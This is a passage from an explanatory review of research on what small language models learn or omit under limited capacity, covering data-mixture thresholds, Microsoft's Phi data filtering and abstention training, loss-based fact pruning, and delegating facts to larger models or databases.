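The simple model can learn each task at the widths tested when it trains on that task alone. A model of width 3, for example, could represent the first three features of the rare task if it trained on nothing else. There is similar evidence that small language models can learn the comparison task, since they followed the same path as large ones when examples were frequent. The evidence is weaker for modular addition, because the smaller models did not learn the general rule at any frequency tested.

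A small model can therefore have enough parameters to represent something and still fail to learn it from a particular mixture of data. The mixture determines which features a model leaves out, but how many it must leave out depends on its size. A model of width 3, for example, can't hold four features at once, whatever the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model more examples of a task may sometimes be more efficient than making the model larger.

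They also argue from published scaling laws that more data can't fully replace size. In these formulas, one part of the error shrinks as the model grows and another shrinks as the data increase. Unlimited data would remove only the second part. A small model could therefore catch up with a slightly larger one by training for longer, but not with a model whose total error is already lower than the part of the small model's error that data can't remove. This argument assumes that the formulas hold even for unlimited data, which the researchers acknowledge may be false.

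They list several other limitations. Their account does not rule out two further explanations, that larger models can represent more and that they learn more from each example. They did not test models above 4B parameters, or models trained for unusually long relative to their size. The lack of longer training runs matters for commercial small models. The 1B model was trained on roughly 160 tokens per parameter, compared with about 13,000 for LFM3-1.7B, so much longer training might enable a 1B model to learn some of the tasks it missed. The inserted tasks were also about as frequent as tasks that models learn from ordinary text, and results might differ for much rarer ones.

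The simple model also allows only one feature per unit of width, and real models may be less restricted. The Decoder's *Researchers pinpoint why larger language models pick up skills* mentions a competing explanation of scaling from a team at MIT, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. If that explanation is right, we can't infer from a language model's width how many features it can hold, although it may still lose rare material first.

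### When a fact is worth the space

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) examined the same problem for facts in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They generated biographies as Allen-Zhu and Li had, mixed them with web text, and trained Pythia models on the mixture. They counted a fact as learned if the model could correctly complete a sentence such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is".

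A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, learned almost none of the biographies of 320,000 people when they made up 25% or less of the training text. Accuracy began to rise steadily only above a share of 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people stayed near zero up to a share of 30%, then reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Even a 30% share, split among 320,000 people, gives each person only about one-millionth of the text.

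The same jump occurred when Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the text constant and enlarged the model from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain size, then rose quickly to over 60%. The jump came at a smaller size when biographies made up more of the text.

A lack of total capacity can't explain the 70-million-parameter model's failure, because it could learn most of the same 320,000 people when their share was high enough. At about 48 bits per person, their details total about 15 million bits, well below the 140 million that 2 bits per parameter would allow.

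Gu and colleagues explain the jumps by comparing the model to someone packing a knapsack of limited size. Each bit of capacity goes where it will lower the average loss the most. The first bits used for web text help a lot because they capture common words and grammar, but each further bit helps less. The benefit of storing a bit of biography depends on how often that fact appears, and is the same for every person in the set because they all appear equally often. An ideal learner would therefore use all its capacity for web text until the next bit there would help less than a bit of biography. It would then store the whole set of biographies before returning to web text.

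This can be expressed mathematically. For a model with capacity M, suppose the lowest achievable loss on web text is

C + A × M^(−α)

where C is the loss that no amount of capacity can remove, and A and α describe how quickly the rest falls. The benefit of one more bit is the slope of this curve, which is proportional to 1/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing only if its frequency exceeds that benefit, so the threshold frequency follows the same power law:

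threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

The two-task example follows the same logic. The common task's remaining error falls roughly as 1/N (α = 1), and the share needed for the rare task falls roughly as 1/N².

To test the formula, Gu and colleagues mixed biographies of 10,000 people into web text, with the biographies making up 1% of the total. They divided the people into 100 groups, each with a different biography frequency, and found the frequency below which accuracy dropped under 80% for each model size. The loss on web text gave an α of 0.283, so the predicted exponent was 1.283, but the measured exponent was 1.152. At the measured rate, a fact must appear about 14 times as often for a model one-tenth the size to learn it.

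### Longer training and real text

To test whether the small models simply needed more time, Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share at 20% and trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long and the 410-million-parameter model for 4 times as long. Accuracy stayed near zero, although each biography appeared hundreds or even thousands of times. At a share of 25%, the smaller model eventually reached 40% accuracy, but this took more than twice as many steps as even an exponential extrapolation from higher shares had predicted. Learning near the threshold may therefore be possible but require too much training to be practical.

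Repetition worked much better in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with junk data, probably because storing biographies that appeared only once would barely lower the loss. Web text, by contrast, contains an almost endless supply of patterns worth storing. The knapsack argument would predict this difference, but neither group compared the two kinds of text directly.

Gu and colleagues also confirmed the jump at different shares in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, but they trained these on only 2 billion and 1 billion tokens respectively, less than one token per parameter. The theory is about models that have finished learning, so these two runs are weak evidence about whether a model of several billion parameters would leave out the same facts after normal training.

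Evidence from released models is broader but less direct. Gu and colleagues tested the Llama-2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about facts from Wikidata. They couldn't count how often each fact appeared in the training text, so they used monthly views of the relevant Wikipedia page as a proxy. Larger models could generally reach 60% accuracy on less popular facts. The popularity required fell roughly as a power law with model size, although the slope differed between families. This is consistent with the knapsack argument, but it could also happen if larger models learn more from each appearance of a fact.

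Real text should also produce smoother changes than the biographies did, because its facts vary in frequency and difficulty and so cross the threshold at different model sizes. Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less visible in mixed material such as Wikipedia. They found similar jumps for one skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to isolated facts.

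Their theory led to the counterintuitive remedy of leaving out some facts so that the rest appear more often. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing when trained on the full set of 1.28 million people, but reached 37% accuracy on that set when trained on only half of them. When the researchers kept 62.5% of the people, each one again appeared too rarely and accuracy fell back to near zero. Another remedy is to add very short versions of the facts, which fit more repetitions into the same number of tokens. For real Wikipedia biographies, this increased the number of facts a model learned by up to 20 times.

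Model size may also affect knowledge differently from skills. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, trained models of three sizes on a fixed mixture of mathematics and knowledge-rich text. Moving from the small to the large model lowered the loss on mathematics 2.4 times as much as moving from small to medium. For knowledge, the ratio was 4.3, so a larger share of the improvement came between the medium and large models. They conclude that models don't divide extra capacity among subjects in fixed proportions. But they took these measurements after 2,000 training steps, when differences in learning speed could still have affected the result.

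Dai and Zheng's theory assumes that all subjects share basic skills, such as grammar and simple logic, but that each also has its own specialized skills. Under this assumption, adding more legal text to the training mixture would leave the model's grammar intact but could displace specialized knowledge of chemistry, even if the amount of chemistry text stayed the same. This is a simplification because specialized subjects do overlap, but the theory's formulas predicted the loss on different mixtures more accurately than earlier formulas did.

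### Memorizing and extrapolating

A small model that can't store every example might learn a general rule instead. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) tested this idea with four models that read text one character at a time and ranged from about 1,500 to 10.6 million parameters.

In one test, the models learned to add and subtract single digits. Barron and White withheld 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5 from training. The smallest model solved all four in each of ten attempts. The three larger models answered every problem they had trained on correctly but never solved the withheld ones. In a second test, the models had to memorize 50 capital cities. The smallest recalled 8% of them, while the others recalled them all.

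Barron and White interpret this as a trade-off in which small models extrapolate and large models memorize. However, when they trained the models on arithmetic and capitals together, none of the four solved the withheld problems. The smallest model got only 31% of the additions and 2% of the capitals right. Adding facts to a model with almost no spare capacity can therefore damage a skill it would otherwise learn.

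The smallest model's success was also very narrow. When Barron and White tested it on problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions and less than 5% of the subtractions right, so it had not learned to add in general. They reported each model's best score from checks made throughout training, including checks on the withheld problems, which favours a model that solves them only some of the time. With just four withheld problems, a small quirk in how a model represents 5 and 7 could decide the outcome.

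*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites these experiments as evidence that limited capacity forces models to prioritize rules over facts, but they can't support a claim that strong. A model with 5,000 parameters could memorize all 196 arithmetic problems in the training set without learning a rule, while even a model with a billion parameters can't memorize trillions of tokens of text. In tests closer to normal training, Huang and colleagues found evidence of the opposite, since the larger models were better at applying rare rules to unseen examples. They suggest that memorizing examples may even be a step towards learning the rule, because a model has to retain several before it can find what they have in common.

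### Rare hazards and rare refusals

None of these experiments included hazardous knowledge or safety training, so applying their results to either is an inference. A method for making a virus spread more easily probably appears rarely in web text and depends on many specialized details. Both would give it low utility, so a small model might not learn it even if nobody removed it from the data.

This would be weak protection. A developer who adds a large collection of biology papers, perhaps to improve medical answers, could raise the method's frequency above the threshold. Someone could also download the model and fine-tune it on virology alone, where the method is no longer rare. If the model failed to learn the method earlier because of the training mixture, it may well have enough capacity to learn it. Virology also overlaps heavily with ordinary medicine, unlike the separate tasks in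 Huang and colleagues' simple model, so the language model may already have learned some of what the method requires.

Small models may lose safety behaviour for the same reason. If a developer scatters a few examples of refusals through the pretraining text, a small model may forget what it learned from one before it reaches the next. A proportion of safety examples that is enough for a large model could then be too low for a small one, and grouping the examples into occasional blocks could increase the forgetting. Gu and colleagues' factor of 14 shouldn't be applied here because it comes from biographies. A general tendency to refuse may be much easier to learn than a person's date of birth, since many different examples reinforce it.

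Small models probably lose finer distinctions sooner. For example, a model has to tell a worried parent the safe dose of a painkiller but withhold advice on poisoning someone with it, and training examples that separate the two cases may be rare. A small model could then refuse both requests or answer both. Developers could check this by training the same small model several times, varying how often and how far apart such examples appear, and testing each version on new requests.

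## Choosing which facts to train on

A small model will not retain all of its training text, but its developer can influence what it leaves out by changing the text. Microsoft removed factual detail from the data for its Phi models to make them better at reasoning. Apple has published research in which removing some facts instead helps a model remember more of the others.

### Trading trivia for reasoning in Phi-3

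Phi is Microsoft's family of small language models. *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) introduces Phi-3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a phone. Microsoft trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens of heavily filtered web pages and synthetic text written by other language models.

Microsoft's filter favoured pages that might improve the model's reasoning and limited the amount of factual detail. Microsoft gave the example of the result of a Premier League football match on a particular day. This might be good training data for a very large model, but Microsoft wanted to remove such information from a small model's data to leave more capacity for reasoning. It called the approach "data optimal", adding in a footnote that "optimal" was an aspiration.

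Phi-3-mini was much better at reasoning than at trivia. It scored 82.5% on GSM-8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, while Mistral 7B, which has nearly twice as many parameters, scored 46.4%. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, Phi-3-mini scored 64.0% and Mistral 7B scored 75.2%. Microsoft attributed the low trivia score to Phi-3-mini's limited capacity and suggested connecting it to a search engine.

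Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-small has 7 billion parameters, almost twice as many as Phi-3-mini, yet it answered fewer TriviaQA questions correctly, scoring only 58.1%. Something in its data or training must have contributed to the lower score.

Filtering out football results also saves very little space. A Premier League season has 380 matches. If storing the date and score of each one takes 13 bits, a season takes about 5,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is 2,500 parameters, or less than one-millionth of Phi-3-mini. The filter would have to remove an enormous number of such details to free a useful amount of space.

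Even then, the model would probably not have stored most of them, since a match result that appears once or twice in trillions of tokens does little to lower the average loss. Such data may do harm mainly by taking up training time, as the junk data did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Phi-3-mini may therefore reason well because more of its training was on reasoning, whether or not the filter freed any capacity.

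Comparing Phi-3-mini with Mistral 7B can't show whether removing match reports from the training text improves a model's mathematics, because the two models differ in size, training text and fine-tuning. A better test would train three copies of one model for the same number of steps. The first would train on the match reports, the second would replace them with mathematics exercises, and the third would replace them with more of the ordinary text already in the mixture. If only the second copy outperformed the first at mathematics, the improvement would be due to the exercises. If the third did too, removing the match reports would itself have helped.

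### What Microsoft changed in Phi-4

In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) describe a later model with 14 billion parameters, somewhat above the usual limit for a small model. They again favoured material dense in reasoning, such as academic papers and programming tutorials, but relied much more on synthetic text. They had language models turn passages from web pages, books and code into exercises, discussions and worked reasoning, producing about 400 billion tokens in 50 broad types. Synthetic text made up most of the training data. Since pretraining covered about 10 trillion tokens, it must have repeated much of this synthetic text.

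One of two reasons Abdin and colleagues give for training on synthetic text is that it is easier to predict. A person writing up a mathematics problem may give the final answer before the steps that lead to it. A model can't work out the answer at that point, so it learns little from trying to predict it. A solution written by a language model normally builds up to the answer, because the language model had to predict each token from those before it.

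The other reason is that if a fact appears only in web forums, a model may associate it with forum posts and fail to produce it in a conversation with a user. Rewriting the fact in the style of an assistant's answer makes it easier for the model to recall, so Microsoft was also trying to make better use of the facts it kept.

Microsoft compared Phi-4 with other models on MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), and SimpleQA (short questions about facts). The table shows some of the scores.

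| Model | Parameters | MATH | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 80.4 | 56.1 | 3.0 |
| Phi-3 | 14 billion | 44.6 | 31.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 75.6 | 42.9 | 5.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 80.0 | 49.0 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | not published | 74.6 | 50.6 | 39.4 |

Phi-4 did better than its teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4o, on both reasoning tests, but GPT-4o scored 13 times as high on SimpleQA. The improvement in mathematics doesn't seem to come from test questions that leaked into the training data, because Phi-4 also outscored much larger models on American school mathematics competitions held in November 2024, after Abdin and colleagues had collected all their data.

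Phi-4 scores higher on reasoning and lower on factual recall than the largest Phi-3 model, which is the same size. Fine-tuning seems to have caused much of the fall in recall, rather than a direct exchange of facts for reasoning. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 was 8.9 points ahead of the Phi-3 model on MATH and only 0.7 points behind on TriviaQA. After further training to handle longer inputs, still before fine-tuning, it was 8.4 points ahead and 1.5 behind. After fine-tuning, its SimpleQA score was half that of the Phi-3 model, a much larger gap, although SimpleQA and TriviaQA contain different questions.

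### Training a model to say it doesn't know

Part of the fall on SimpleQA probably comes from training Phi-4 to abstain, or decline questions it can't answer correctly. Abdin and colleagues asked the model each trivia question several times to see how often it was right. They then built fine-tuning examples that gave the correct answer to questions the model usually got right and declined to answer those it usually got wrong. They also added examples that declined to answer impossible questions.

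Like other refusals, abstaining can lower a factual score without removing any knowledge. Suppose a model guesses at all of 100 hard questions and gets 7 right and 93 wrong. After abstention training, it attempts only 20 and gets 4 right and 16 wrong. Its correct answers fall by almost half, but it gives 77 fewer false ones. A user who can't check the answers is much better off with the model that abstains.

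A single SimpleQA score therefore can't show whether Phi-4 stores fewer facts than Phi-3. Separate counts of right, wrong and declined answers show how a model's behaviour has changed. To find out what the model still knows, a researcher would also have to make it guess at the questions it declined, or test it before the abstention training.

Abstention is especially useful when a developer has deliberately left facts out of a model, because users don't know which ones are missing. But the examples used to teach abstention depend on what the model knew when the developer tested it. If an update or compression later makes the model lose facts, it may still answer questions about them confidently, so the developer should repeat the test on the version that users will run.

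Abdin and colleagues isolated the effects of some choices about data, finding, for instance, that questions written by people were substantially more effective for training than synthetic ones. But comparing Phi-4 with Phi-3 can't isolate the effect of leaving out facts, because Microsoft also changed the synthetic text, the web filters, the order of training and the fine-tuning.

### Why too many facts lower accuracy

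*Cram Less to Fit More* (Ye, Feldman and Talwar, 2026) studies more directly the effect of leaving out facts. It compares fact accuracy, the share of facts a model can state correctly, with the best accuracy the model's capacity allows. The paper shows that accuracy falls short of this limit whenever the facts in the training data contain more information than the model can hold.

As a simplified example, suppose a model can store 1,000 bits and its training data contain 200 unrelated facts. Each fact has 1,024 equally likely answers, so storing it completely takes 10 bits. The model has space for half of the information, and it could use that space in either of these ways.

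| Use of the 1,000 bits | Average loss per fact | Correct answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 bits on each of the 200 facts | 5 bits | about 6 |
| 10 bits on each of 100 facts, none on the others | 5 bits | about 100 |

A model that spreads its capacity evenly over 200 facts stores 5 bits about each, which narrows 1,024 possible answers to 32. A guess among 32 is right about 3% of the time, so the model can state hardly any of the facts. Training does not favor learning fewer facts completely, because the average loss is 5 bits whether the model learns half of every fact or all of half the facts. If the developer removes 100 facts from the data, the model has just enough capacity to learn the other 100 completely, and it can then answer half of the original 200 questions.

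The example is compatible with the plateau that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, because models that store the same number of bits can answer many questions correctly or very few.

Real training doesn't divide capacity so evenly. *The Cost of Compression* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines the effects of limited memory alone. If all the facts in the training data share one fixed store, adding facts leaves fewer bits for each, so the model recalls a smaller proportion of them. But the number of errors over all possible questions doesn't have to rise, because the model now stores some information about more of them. Overall accuracy gets worse only if there is another problem, which could be that the model is forced to divide its memory evenly, that learning one fact interferes with another, or that the test concentrates on the facts that compete for space.

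Limited capacity therefore explains why a model can't answer every question, but not why it answers fewer than its capacity allows. That shortfall depends on how training allocates the capacity. One possible cause is the interference that Huang and colleagues found in small models, where training on common examples undoes what the model learned from rare ones.

### Why uneven frequency makes it worse

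Ye and colleagues also found that accuracy falls further below the limit when some facts appear much more often than others, as they do in ordinary text. These frequencies often follow a power law. In its simplest form, the second most common fact appears half as often as the most common one, the third appears one-third as often, and so on.

Suppose a training text contains 100 million mentions of a million different facts. If every fact appeared equally often, each would appear 100 times. Under this power law, the most common fact appears about 7 million times, the fact in the middle of the ranking 14 times and the rarest 7 times. The most common 1% of facts account for 68% of mentions, and the rarer half for less than 5%.

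Most repetitions of the most common facts are wasted, because a model learns almost nothing from repetitions of a fact it has already stored. Fourteen mentions are probably too few for a small model to store a fact reliably, even if it has the space. It may also store some rare facts only partly, which uses capacity without producing a correct answer.

### Selecting facts by their loss

A developer could correct both problems by hand with a complete list of the facts in the data and a count of how often each appears. No such list exists for trillions of tokens of web text, so Ye and colleagues base their selection on the training loss alone, which the training software already calculates.

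A loss close to zero means that the model has stored a fact. If the loss stays high throughout training, the fact uses training time, and perhaps some capacity, but the model never learns to state it. The plain-language summary of *Cram Less to Fit More* describes such facts as taking up space without being learnable. The paper's method leaves them out of the training data and puts more emphasis on rarer facts that the model can learn. This reduces the number of facts the model has to store and makes their frequencies more even.

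Gu and colleagues had already shown that a model could learn more when they removed half of the people in their data, but they didn't use the loss to choose whom to keep. Selecting by loss should waste less, because it keeps the facts the model is already learning. The selection depends on the model's size, so a developer would have to repeat it for each size.

You can't tell from a high loss alone why a model is failing to learn a fact, though. The fact may be rare, or the text may express it confusingly. It may also be false, in which case other pages will contradict it and keep the loss high. Loss also doesn't measure how important a fact is, so a product's serial number and the only effective treatment for a rare disease could have the same loss.

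### What the selected data achieved

Ye and colleagues first tested their method on partly artificial datasets of high-entropy facts, which have so many plausible answers that guessing hardly helps. The method raised accuracy to the limit set by the model's capacity. This is strong evidence that training on unselected data had kept accuracy down, since the model had room for the extra facts. But these facts are also the most favourable case for the method, because a model can't work out one from another.

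They then trained GPT2-Small, a model with 110 million parameters, from scratch on Wikipedia text in which the facts about people, places and other entities were marked. With the selected data, it memorized 1.3 times as many of these facts as with standard training, matching a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the full text.

The small model probably compares so well with the larger one partly because the larger one learned far fewer facts than it could hold. At 2 bits per parameter, 110 million parameters could hold 220 million bits and 1.3 billion could hold 2.6 billion, about 12 times as much. Yet when both were trained on the same full text, the larger model learned only about 1.3 times as many facts. It probably fell short either because many facts appeared too rarely or because it spread its capacity over too many of them. The larger model might well move ahead again if its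 data were selected for its own size.

The result shows that training on ordinary text can leave a small model knowing noticeably less than it could. For GPT2-Small, pruning the data gave a 30% improvement, which is useful but much smaller than the gap in capacity between the two models. The result therefore doesn't mean that a developer can prune the data and replace any model with one a tenth of its size.

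Ye and colleagues report that the selection didn't harm general language ability. This is plausible because the method removes facts the model was failing to learn anyway, and other sentences teach the same grammar and vocabulary. However, a model with 110 million parameters trained on an encyclopedia has little ability in mathematics, programming or conversation to lose. A commercial model needs these abilities, and removing pages that state rare facts may also remove useful reasoning or examples of an uncommon language, so its developer would need to test those abilities separately.

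As of early October 2026, no independent researchers appear to have repeated the experiments or directly criticized them. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026), a theoretical paper about false statements by language models, cites the finding that pruning makes better use of limited memory but doesn't retest it. The most useful replication would apply the method to a model of one to four billion parameters trained on a normal mixture of web text, code and conversation.

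### Facts that answer more than one question

Some facts are worth more space than others because a model can derive further answers from them. *The Cost of Compression* analyses the simplest case, in which each basic fact answers a fixed number of questions. The year a university was founded, for example, also gives the year of its centenary and its age in 2026. If each basic fact takes 10 bits and answers three questions, 1,000 bits cover 300 questions instead of 100. The paper concludes that reasoning doesn't remove the limit on memory but can reduce the number of independent facts a model has to store.

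The best argument for Microsoft's policy is probably that good reasoning lets a model get more answers out of the facts it has, so some of the space or training time spent on reasoning also helps with factual questions. The argument doesn't extend to what *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* calls atomic facts, such as a football result or the name of a village's only doctor.

### Who decides that a fact is expendable

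Nobody in either approach looks at each fact and decides whether users can do without it. Microsoft's staff set the general policy for Phi-4, and small classifiers trained on about a million judgements by language models applied it to the web. Abdin and colleagues noticed that this process favoured pages with scientific and technical keywords, so they built a separate process to bring back more material on subjects such as art, history and travel. They could correct this bias because it affected whole subjects, but a bias against one region's history or one rare disease would be much harder to notice.

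Another of their filters removed questions that a language model answered entirely inconsistently, as too hard or ambiguous. That makes sense for mathematics, but a model also tends to answer inconsistently when it doesn't know a fact. The filter may therefore have removed questions about obscure facts just because an earlier model didn't know them.

Ye and colleagues' method selects facts by their loss, which doesn't measure how useful a fact is to anyone. It drops the facts that are hardest for the model to learn, which are likely to include many rare ones. But it also gives more weight to rare facts the model can learn, so it may be fairer to rare facts than ordinary training is. The dropped facts are probably too rare or difficult for the model to have learned anyway.

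The topics in *Predictable Confabulations* range from climate change to preventing rural pupils from dropping out of school, and by its measure, climate change is represented about 37,500 times as heavily in the training data. The paper also cites evidence that models recall facts about some parts of the world much better than others. It predicts that choosing data more carefully should help most with topics that appear slightly too rarely for a model to recall, since a modest increase in frequency would be enough. It only observed trained models, so it can't show that increasing the frequency would have this effect, but Ye and colleagues' results suggest it would.

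Another reason to drop some rare facts is that many of them are wrong. Li gathered candidate questions from Wikidata for the study of released models, and about 33% to 46% of the most obscure ones, across various types of fact, failed an independent check against the web. A small model that stored all such material would use some of its limited capacity on errors. But the loss alone can't distinguish a wrong entry from a correct one that few people have written about.

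A developer can limit the damage by deciding in advance which facts to protect. A hypothetical list of 100,000 dangerous pairs among 2,000 medicines would cover some of about two million possible pairs, and recording which ones are on the list would take roughly 570,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that is under 300,000 parameters, or about 0.03% of a billion-parameter model. The list would fit easily, but the developer has to exempt these facts from pruning and repeat each one often enough, in varied wording, for the model to learn it, which leaves less of the training text for everything else.

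Pruning facts to save space also needs a different standard of success from removing hazardous text. Nobody is harmed if a model still remembers a few football results after its developer drops them from the training data. Removing a useful fact by mistake matters more, because a user who asks about two medicines cannot know that a filter removed the warning about combining them.

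## Leaving facts to an outside source

A developer can leave a fact out of a model's parameters and still let the model fetch it when a user asks. Ye and colleagues drop facts whose loss stays high. With delegation, the developer instead trains the model to call a database or a larger model at the point in a sentence where the fact belongs. The model therefore has to learn to predict, before it writes a word, whether it is likely to get that word wrong.

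### When a wrong prediction is harmless

*LaCy* (Ujváry, Béthune and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer who relied only on high token loss to decide when a model needs help would waste many calls to an outside source. If a text continues "The" with "cat" where the model predicts "time", the loss is high, but the prediction is not a factual error. If the model continues "Alan Turing was an English" with "linguist" instead of "mathematician", the prediction is a factual error, and the loss may be no higher.

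Ujváry and colleagues call a predicted token acceptable if it leads to a statement that agrees with the original text and keeps its meaning. For example, an article describes Entre Campos station in Lisbon as part of the Yellow line. A model that predicts "metro" instead of "Yellow" doesn't match the text, but the prediction is acceptable because the station is part of the metro. Mozart was born in 1756, so if a model has written "17" for his birth year, predicting a 6 next is unacceptable because no year in the 1760s can be right.

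The researchers compared loss with acceptability on 112 Wikipedia documents, or about 44,000 tokens. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether the prediction of a model with 1.3 billion parameters was acceptable at each position. Loss was a good predictor of whether the model would match the text exactly, both for facts and for other words. But where the loss was high, predictions of names, dates and other facts were much more likely to be unacceptable than predictions of ordinary words.

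### Training a model to call

LaCy combines the loss with spaCy, a free program that labels names and grammatical roles. Ujváry and colleagues added rules so that it also marks numbers and many nouns that describe a person or thing, such as "lawyer" in "She was a lawyer". It marks only the first mention of a fact, because the model can copy later mentions from earlier in the text.

The model's vocabulary gets one extra token, CALL. During training, the software replaces the correct next token with CALL if spaCy marks that token as factual and its loss is among the highest in the batch. SpaCy marked about 25% of tokens as factual. Ujváry and colleagues delegated the 60% of these with the highest loss, which comes to 15% of all tokens. The model's loss on each token is then

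−log p(CALL), if the token is delegated

−log p(actual next token), if it is not

Suppose a training text reads "Mozart was born in Salzburg". After "Mozart was born in", the model's best guess is "Vienna", and its loss on "Salzburg" is 7.32. That is a probability of about 1 in 1,500 if the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual in training software. Because spaCy marks "Salzburg" as factual and the loss is high, training makes the model more likely to output CALL at this point and doesn't teach it to predict "Salzburg". If the model had already given "Salzburg" a high probability, it would have kept learning the word as normal.

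When a user later types "Mozart was born in", the model should produce CALL. The software then sends all the text so far to a larger model and adds that model's most likely next token to the text, and the small model continues from there. The larger model's token goes into the answer even if it is wrong.

The rule adapts to what is hard for a particular model, but the 15% share is fixed. A larger model therefore delegates as many tokens as a smaller one, even if it has the capacity to learn more of them. A fact delegated early may also stay delegated, because the model then gets less of the training that would lower its loss on that fact.

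### How much the calls helped

Ujváry and colleagues trained models with 334 million parameters for about 16 passes over a Wikipedia dataset of 3 billion tokens. They then had the models write biographies of 183 people. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, answered the calls, which made up about 22% of the tokens. They scored the biographies with FactScore, which splits a text into single claims and gives the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

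They also asked the models factual questions, many about obscure subjects, with the calls switched off. The aim is a low score, because correct answers suggest that facts have leaked into the parameters.

Ujváry and colleagues compared LaCy with three other ways of choosing which tokens to delegate. In the simplest, the model delegates a token whenever its best prediction has a low probability. The second adapts Rho-1, an earlier method that compares the model's loss on each token with that of a reference model that has had more training. It delegates the tokens where this difference is lowest, since further training is unlikely to help much with them. The third uses labels that Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) produced with a language model judge for *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*.

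| Method | FactScore with calls (%) | Questions answered without calls (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 15.9 | 18.5 |
| Calls when its prediction is weak | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| Language model as judge | 21.0 | 14.3 |
| Rho-1 | 21.6 | 15.9 |
| LaCy | 22.7 | 11.3 |

LaCy had the best score on both tests. Its lead over Rho-1 on biographies was only about one point, but it also came first when Ujváry and colleagues delegated 10% of training tokens instead of 15%, and when they used models with 1.3 billion parameters. LaCy also took less time and less expensive hardware to prepare. Labelling a billion tokens took 152 hours on one ordinary processor core, compared with 233 hours on a graphics processor for the language-model judge.

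However, much of the 334-million-parameter model's improvement comes from letting a better model write part of the text. When it had no delegation training and handed over 22% of its tokens at random, its score still rose from 15.9% to 19.0%, nearly half of LaCy's gain. Random calls slightly lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's score.

Llama 3.2 1B scored 34.2% when it wrote the biographies alone, so the combination was much less accurate than the model answering the calls. Qwen 3 32B, a better source with 32 billion parameters, scored 79% alone when it had each person's Wikipedia article to read, but the combination scored only 31.7% when Qwen answered the small model's calls. A small model that still writes most of the text can make false claims without calling, and a correct answer is of little use if the rest of the sentence is false, as when it dates a film that never existed. In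 one sample, the LaCy-trained model correctly called the actor Errol Flynn an Australian but gave his birth year as 1897, twelve years too early.

Ujváry and colleagues also state that their 334-million-parameter model beats Llama 2-7B. They cite Zhao and colleagues for a Llama 2-7B score of 21.1%, but Zhao and colleagues report that score for Pythia-1B. Llama 2-7B scored 34.0%, well above LaCy.

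### Was capacity the problem?

The experiments with LaCy don't show that the models had run out of capacity, which is the usual argument for delegation. Without delegation, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 16.0% on biographies, about the same as the 334-million-parameter model. With LaCy, it scored 22.0%, slightly less than the smaller model. If limited capacity had caused most of the errors, four times as many parameters should have helped.

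Training time is a more likely cause. Sixteen passes over Wikipedia give a rare fact perhaps a few dozen appearances, far fewer than the 1,000 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to reach 2 bits per parameter. Leaving facts to an outside source is still useful, because the model doesn't have to store facts that rarely appeared in its training data. But a developer could also train for longer or repeat the important facts more often.

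If delegation had freed a lot of space, the models might also have improved at other tasks. On four tests of general language understanding, LaCy averaged 39.9% and the model without delegation 39.6%. Guessing would give 33.3%, so both models scored too low for the comparison to be very informative, though it does suggest that leaving out facts did no obvious harm.

### Beyond Wikipedia

Wikipedia suits LaCy because many of its facts are single names, dates and places. Even so, in two Wikipedia articles that Ujváry and colleagues labelled by hand, spaCy found only about two-thirds of the tokens they considered factual.

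They don't expect the same rule to work for mathematics or programming, where a token's correctness often depends on the whole document. Changing a plus sign to a minus sign can ruin a proof, even though the sign isn't a name or a date. Medical advice probably falls in between. A model could delegate a dose, which is a single number, but the decision to stop a treatment depends on several facts about the patient. A developer would have to repeat the acceptability study for each kind of text to find out which errors matter and how to recognize them.

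### Looking facts up in a database

A larger model can answer almost any call, but its owner can't easily correct a fact in it. Zhao and colleagues, who work at Cornell University, use a database instead. Each entry has three parts, such as

(Napoleon, birth date) → August 15, 1769

They had GPT-4o mark such facts in 1,000 documents, then used the cleaned results to train a smaller model that labelled the rest of the same Wikipedia dataset, producing 54.6 million entries. The labelled training text contains a lookup before each fact. For example, "Napoleon was born on" is followed by a query for his birth date, the date from the database, and then the date in the original sentence. The database's answer is left out of the loss. The model learns to write the query and copy the result, so memorizing the date would do little to reduce the loss.

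In use, the model writes a query and the software looks for the closest match in the database. The software rejects matches that aren't close enough, so a missing fact produces a failed lookup that it can detect. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which software adds relevant documents to a question, lacks this advantage because the model has learned facts in the usual way and may fall back on them if the documents don't help.

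Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-parameter model scored 31.9% on FactScore, compared with 14.0% for a standard model of the same size trained on the same text. On obscure questions from PopQA, it scored 50.8% and the standard model scored 22.7%. These gains are much larger than LaCy's, partly because the database holds the facts from the text that the tests draw on. The number of lookups also had no fixed limit.

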